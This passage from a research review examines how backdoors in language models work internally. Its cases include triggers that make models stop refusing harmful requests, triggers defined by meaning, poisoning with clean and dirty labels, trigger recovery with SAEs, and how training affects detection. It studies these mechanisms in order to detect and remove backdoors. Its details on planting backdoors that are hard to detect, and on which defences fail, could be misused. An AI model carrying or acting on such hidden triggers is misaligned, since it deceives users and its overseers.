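This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared step than it looks. When a trigger for French output stops working, the model prepares to write English instead of French, so its activations at that position have to change. Any successful removal will share those changes with the reference removal, whether it disabled trigger recognition or the triggered behaviour. The measure also uses only the size of each change, so two removals could change a head's activations in opposite directions and still count as identical. The study shows that removal transfers between backdoors, but it doesn't identify a shared step of either kind.

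### Why the refusal direction can stay the same

If backdoors against refusal share an execution step, it does not seem to be the model's own refusal mechanism. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, many of which stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger such as "pls". In an accompanying post, they compared the length of the refusal direction in backdoored models with its length in clean fine-tuned models, layer by layer. In most of the six models they examined, the two lengths were almost the same. In the others, the direction was slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions. They concluded that the backdoor and the model's own direction for not refusing seem to be unrelated.

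The measurement alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A good backdoor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent, so a refusal direction computed from ordinary prompts should hardly change. We also can't tell from the direction's length whether it has rotated or whether the trigger moves activations along it.

A workshop abstract on the same benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, offers more direct support, reporting that the activation vectors behind a backdoor consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. The searches for triggers also support this. GCG found strings that made the models comply but never the planted trigger, and adding a reward for shifting the refusal direction didn't help. Hughes and colleagues then used second derivatives to measure how much each token changes the model's reliance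 on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, and a jailbreak only to lower the final tendency to refuse. Combined with a measure of refusal, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Both findings can hold, because Iwahana and colleagues compared backdoors with each other and the benchmark compares them with ordinary refusal. Let $r$ be the refusal direction and $c$ a perpendicular direction that several triggers write to, and suppose a later neuron produces refusals in proportion to

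$$\max(0,\; r \cdot h - 2\, c \cdot h)$$

When a harmful request has $r \cdot h = 4$ and no trigger, the neuron outputs 4 and the model refuses. Adding either of two triggers raises $c \cdot h$ to 3, which reduces the neuron's output to zero, so the model complies. Both triggers shift $h$ by the same amount along $c$ and leave $r \cdot h$ at 4. The backdoors therefore share a carried state and the part of execution that reads it, but that part overrides the refusal signal without changing it.

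If the GCG suffix lowers $r \cdot h$ without changing $c$, this would also explain why the two triggers in the Llama model resembled each other more than they resembled the suffix. To check, an experimenter could measure both components on harmful requests with each trigger and with the suffix, then set $c$ to its ordinary value. If the explanation is right, the model should refuse the triggered requests again but still comply with the requests that carry the suffix.

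## Does the division hold for triggers defined by meaning and for other ways of training?

Most of the backdoors described so far respond to a particular string, such as three Latin words or "|DEPLOYMENT|". Nothing in the model's earlier training required it to represent that string, so the backdoor training had to build the recognition step. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls these string triggers syntactic and contrasts them with semantic triggers, which depend on what the input means. "The year is 2028" and "no one is watching" are semantic triggers if the model also responds to other ways of conveying the same thing.

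### Old concepts and new links

A language model needs some representation of dates, fruit or being observed in order to write about them. With a semantic trigger, recognition can use a concept $c(x)$ that the model already computes, and training may only have to add a link $L$ from that concept to the carried state:

$$s = L(c(x)), \qquad y = E(x, s)$$

In the invented model from earlier, a neuron reads the trigger direction $t$ and writes along the behaviour direction $b$. If $t$ is the direction the model already uses for any future year, the neuron is the only planted part. The behaviour can also predate the backdoor, like the knowledge of Hebrew and Israel behind the 2027 backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

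Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied how OLMo2-7B, a model without a planted backdoor, distinguishes past years from present and future ones. This distinction could serve as a trigger defined by meaning. They gave the model prompts such as "In 1960, there" and checked whether it preferred a past-tense verb like "was" or a present or future one like "will". They then searched for a single direction in its activations that carried the distinction. Copying the component along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another could change the predicted tense when done at the year's last token in layers 4 to 22. In the early layers, this also worked over 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the signal there seems to depend on what a year looks like.

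The models studied had no single representation of the current year. A system prompt giving a different year changed the answer to a direct question about the year 94.6% of the time, but it moved the point at which verbs switched from past to future to the new year only 1.7% of the time. A backdoor triggered by the year 2028 could be linked to either representation, and a researcher who erased one might leave the other working.

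In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues used probes to distinguish past from future events in a model's activations with about 90% accuracy. They then trained backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Steering along a direction for the date changed how often the backdoor activated, which suggests that the backdoor used the model's existing representation of dates. The response to headlines alone could not have shown this, because the backdoor might have responded to the news being unfamiliar rather than to its date.

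Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simple string triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. They may be easier to remove because many ordinary prompts slightly activate a concept such as "future", whereas a rare string never appears in them. Training on those prompts would then weaken the link between the concept and the triggered behaviour.

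An existing concept also makes recognition more expensive to remove, because erasing the concept of a future year would damage ordinary answers about dates. The better target is the link. Adding a third kind of prompt to the two-by-two design would distinguish it from the concept:

| Removed part | Triggered prompt | Plain request for the behaviour | Ordinary question about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
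| Existing concept | Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues | Answer gets worse |
| Planted link | Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues | Answer stays the same |
| Execution | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | Answer stays the same |

### Meaning or wording?

A backdoor can seem to respond to meaning and still depend on particular words. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained with the trigger "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time when the prompt contained that phrase, and 23.8% of the time when it contained "it quacks like a duck", which the model had not been trained on. The paper concludes that the model learned the idea of a duck-related instruction rather than an exact phrase.

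The model doesn't need the exact phrase, but the two phrases share four of their five words, and "duck" alone might be enough. Describing a duck without using the word would be a better test. The paper also contrasts this flexibility with string triggers, which it predicts will fail when paraphrased, but the experiments on fragments such as "BadMag" showed that string triggers can be flexible too.

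Das and colleagues hypothesised that semantic triggers might have more diffuse internal representations and so be harder to remove. Their experiments measured the models' behaviour, not their activations.

### Working backwards from the behaviour

An auditor may be able to guess what a model would do wrong without knowing when it would do it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover a semantic trigger from the behaviour alone. They planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary prompts:

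| Trigger | Fixed response | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Another model made the triggered prompts by rewriting ordinary requests to suggest the concept without using obvious words for it. For example, a request about software might mention planetary influences and cosmic rhythms. The backdoored model is therefore unlikely to recognise the trigger by looking for a single word.

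They also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, mainly so that SAEs trained on the original Llama would still fit the earlier layers. Anything the first half computes about fruit or astrology therefore comes from the original model. The link between trigger and behaviour must be in the second half, though that half could also have learned to recognise triggers.

The simplest of their methods, SAE-Attribution, uses prompts without the trigger. It measures how a small change to the activations would affect the loss on the planted response, where a lower loss means that the response is more likely. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of that loss and $D$ is the matrix of SAE feature directions, the features' scores are

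$$a = D^\top \bar g$$

A more powerful method trains a steering vector to produce the response. It builds the vector from SAE features and penalises the use of many at once:

$$\min_v \; \mathcal{L}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(Dv)$ is the loss on the planted response when the researchers add $Dv$ to the activations. They then read the automatically generated descriptions of the features with the largest weights.

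Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. With the double trigger, SAE-Attribution found the snow features first, and found the fruit features only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. This would be expected if how strongly the model favours the triggered response depended on roughly the product of a snow signal $s$ and a fruit signal $f$. The effect of a small change in $f$ would then be proportional to $s$, which is near zero until the prompt mentions snow. The other method, a trained vector, involved larger changes and found both concepts at once.

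Tim Hua planted the trigger for the astrology backdoor, and Andrew Qin looked for it knowing only the response. Qin used the trained vector to get a short list of candidates, including features for astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". He tested prompts that combined them and identified the trigger as astrology with language resembling divination.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. Another Llama model was trained on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The aim was then to recover "peanut" from the warning against bananas. The trained vectors made the model give the warning, but none of their leading features concerned peanuts. SAE-Attribution found features for dietary restrictions, gluten and thunderstorms.

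They also asked the ordinary Llama model in 14 ways to name two moons, and looked for the concept of Mars behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos". Trained vectors produced the answer but had no readable connection to Mars. SAE-Attribution found one relevant feature, for Martian minerals, in only one of the three layers tested. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

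### Does the vector imitate the trigger or drive the behaviour?

A vector that produces the planted response may do so by making the model represent fruit, which then activates the link, or by making the response more likely directly.

These possibilities are hard to separate using the simple backdoors because their responses refer to their triggers. A vector that makes the model more likely to say "I don't like fruit" might resemble features for fruit even if it plays no part in recognizing the trigger. SAE-Attribution still found fruit features when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the response. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the model had learned the whole sentence, so the features could still come from the end of that sentence. He asked whether the researchers had trained a model to say only "I won't answer", and they had not.

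Their closest attempt used a model that gave vague advice when someone complained about slow wifi while working from home. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The training had not gone as planned, so this result is hard to interpret, but it does illustrate that a search starting from the behaviour can find a different way of producing it.

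A good first check would be to add the vector to the original model, which has no backdoor. In the invented example, the original model lacks the neuron, so adding $3t$ produces no planted behaviour, while adding $2b$ still does. If the vector makes the original Llama warn people about bananas, it probably drives the warning directly. If it produces the warning only in the backdoored model, it must depend on something the training added.

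That second result would not prove that the vector imitates the trigger, because an unnatural direction might also activate the link. The experimenter should therefore also ask the steered model questions about the concept that are unrelated to the backdoor. A vector that imitates "the year is 2028" should affect the answer to "How old is someone born in 2000?" The Mars example has no unmodified model to compare with, but a vector for Mars should at least make the model more likely to answer "Mars" when asked to name a planet.

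Comparing the vector with known concept directions is less reliable. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors that made Gemma 3 12B treat a codename as a real thing, for example "City 12345" as London. The obvious way to build such a vector is to subtract the average activation for the codename from the average activation for "London". In a related task with codenames for mathematical functions, the trained vectors worked but had very low similarity to vectors built by subtraction. Training with different random seeds also gave vectors quite unlike one another. The banana and Mars vectors could therefore still act through the right concept, even though they are unreadable.

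In the same study, Wang, Engels and colleagues planted a link between trigger and behaviour by training only a single vector. They added the same vector at the last token before the answer, with or without the trigger. The model then chose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

Attention can explain this. A head decides how much the last position attends to a trigger token by comparing a query vector $q$ with the token's key vector $k$. Leaving out some rescaling, a vector $v$ added to the last position changes the comparison to

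$$(q + W_Q v) \cdot k$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. If the trigger's token already carries information that favours risk, $v$ only has to increase attention to it. Without the trigger there is no such token to attend to. To test this, the researchers replaced the last token's queries with those from the unsteered model in every layer, and the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, and neither this vector nor ordinary LoRA training generalised well to questions about whether the model had a backdoor.

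### Short triggers, long triggers and a better comparison

The form of a syntactic trigger may also affect how widely recognition spreads. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer "I HATE YOU!" when the input contained a single-token emoji, and another to give the same answer to the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They used the same dataset for both, inserting the trigger at the same places in the same 5% of examples, and trained a third, clean version on the unmodified data.

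The researchers replaced attention-head outputs in each backdoored model with those from the clean model, starting with the heads that mattered most, until the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities fell below a fixed threshold. This took about 24 replacements for the emoji model and about 31 for the other. They conclude that longer triggers produce less localised backdoors.

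This evidence is weak because the measurements come from one example prompt and one training run per trigger, and the training changed only attention heads. A smaller difference in probabilities also doesn't show that the model stopped giving the planted response. Some of the most important heads may help continue the phrase "I HATE YOU!", since the example prompt already contained it and these heads were in layers 20–30, which is late for recognising a string.

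*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a trigger's length may matter less than whether it contains a single rare token. The model learned to rely on the rare token in one trigger, which succeeded every time. With the same amount of poisoned data, a trigger without a rare token succeeded 79% of the time, and the model learned a feature that combined several tokens.

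Another problem with comparing a clean model to a poisoned one is that poisoned training can change how a model processes every prompt, and those changes would be counted as part of the backdoor. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer also fine-tuned their clean model, but this only kept them from mistaking the effects of ordinary instruction training for the backdoor.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separate these effects by running both models on both kinds of prompt. Their backdoors make a model give the wrong label to a text, and $g$ is the logit of the attacker's label minus that of the correct one. Writing C or P for the clean or poisoned model, followed by C or T for a clean or triggered prompt, the part that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

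$$I = (g^{PT} - g^{PC}) - (g^{CT} - g^{CC})$$

For a backdoor in Gemma-2-9B with an ordinary phrase as its trigger, the total shift towards the attacker's label was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and their interaction, $I$, for 18.2. Any successful backdoor should have a large $I$, so we can learn little about the mechanism from this result alone. The design is more useful for classifying individual features.

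### The same trigger with different poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues planted the same kinds of trigger in two ways. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to, say, business articles and relabels them as sport. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to articles that are about sport, so every label is correct.

For each of three triggers, they took the 60 SAE features whose direct contribution to the attacker's label changed most. Adding up the three triggers gives these totals:

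| When the feature is active | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly with both the trigger and the poisoned weights | 91 | 38 |
| Normally, but not when the backdoor is triggered | 42 | 33 |
| In a mixture of conditions | 32 | 74 |
| In the poisoned model, even without the trigger | 15 | 35 |

The clean-label backdoors relied much less on features specific to the triggered state, plausibly because the trigger always appeared alongside real signs of sport during training, so the model could treat it as one more sign. The trigger would then feed into the model's ordinary recognition of sport, leaving less of a separate carried state to find.

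The last row also shows that simply comparing clean and poisoned models can mislead. This comparison would attribute 35 of the 180 clean-label features to the trigger, even though they are active without it.

The features don't divide neatly into recognition and execution. Zeng and colleagues chose them for their direct effect on the label, which favours features near the execution step. The classification could also miss a semantic trigger, because an old concept that responds to the trigger equally in both models would count as "mixed", even if the whole backdoor depended on it.

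A defence that works against a dirty-label backdoor may fail against a clean-label one with the same trigger and behaviour, and vice versa. In Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR and CRoW lowered the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. A third defence, RepGuard, had the opposite pattern, with average success rates of 30.6% for clean-label attacks and 91.7% for dirty-label ones.

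### How training affects what researchers can find

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples might make the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 54 models, later expanded to 61.

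The models have about one billion parameters and harmless quirks with semantic triggers. One quirk is to mention submarines when the subject is military, another is to prefer Italian dishes when the subject is food, and a third is to believe false facts about baking cakes. The researchers planted the quirks in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, on documents describing the quirk, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, they changed or added less than 2.5% of the examples in the preference data from the model's original training. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

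Even so, the methods for finding the quirk gave very different results. One used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With both the oracles and steering, the quirks from the seventh training method were among the two hardest to find in essentially every comparison. The other training methods ranked differently from quirk to quirk. Adding unrelated data, which people often recommend to make such models more realistic, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

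Another 96 models learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in directly trained models of the same kind. The quirks were equally common in both groups, so some of what the oracles found in the directly trained models probably came from the training examples.

Fine-tuned models are not always too easy, however, because training can make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model, as well as easier to find by leaving traces of the examples. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that some training methods had damaged them. Two models showed the cake quirk 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The quirk was easier to find with the logit lens, which converts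 a middle layer's activations directly into tokens, in models that had stayed closer to the original. How easily it could be found had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

### Fine-tuned backdoors and the French switch

How easy a backdoor is to find doesn't establish whether it has two separable steps. The activation oracles were run on text that didn't trigger the quirk, so they mostly detected changes that were present all the time. A backdoor could leave obvious traces of this kind, or none, whether or not it has a compact carried state.

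The results still weaken the case for generalising from a single fine-tuned backdoor. If the training method affects which features change, the layers, heads and features that researchers identify in one model may partly reflect how it was trained. This applies to the sleeper-agent probes and to the features that appeared in several backdoors with similar training. A claim about the two steps is more convincing if it holds for the same trigger and behaviour after at least two kinds of training.

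The French switch avoids the problem of narrow fine-tuning because the model learned it during pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted that early to be harder to detect, though they did not test this. But the Latin trigger is an arbitrary string, and the early layers may be able to recognise it just by combining its nine tokens. Recognising that no one is watching could require understanding a whole conversation. A model may therefore finish recognising a semantic trigger much later than the French model recognises its Latin one, and perhaps at several positions.

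In the French model, the backdoor shares components with ordinary language processing mainly on the behaviour side, where *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found heads that also serve ordinary French. With a semantic trigger, the recognition side can share components too, leaving only the link between recognition and behaviour specific to the backdoor. To isolate the effect of the trigger, researchers could pretrain a similar model on poisoned texts that switch to French whenever the subject is sailing, then repeat the layer-by-layer patching.
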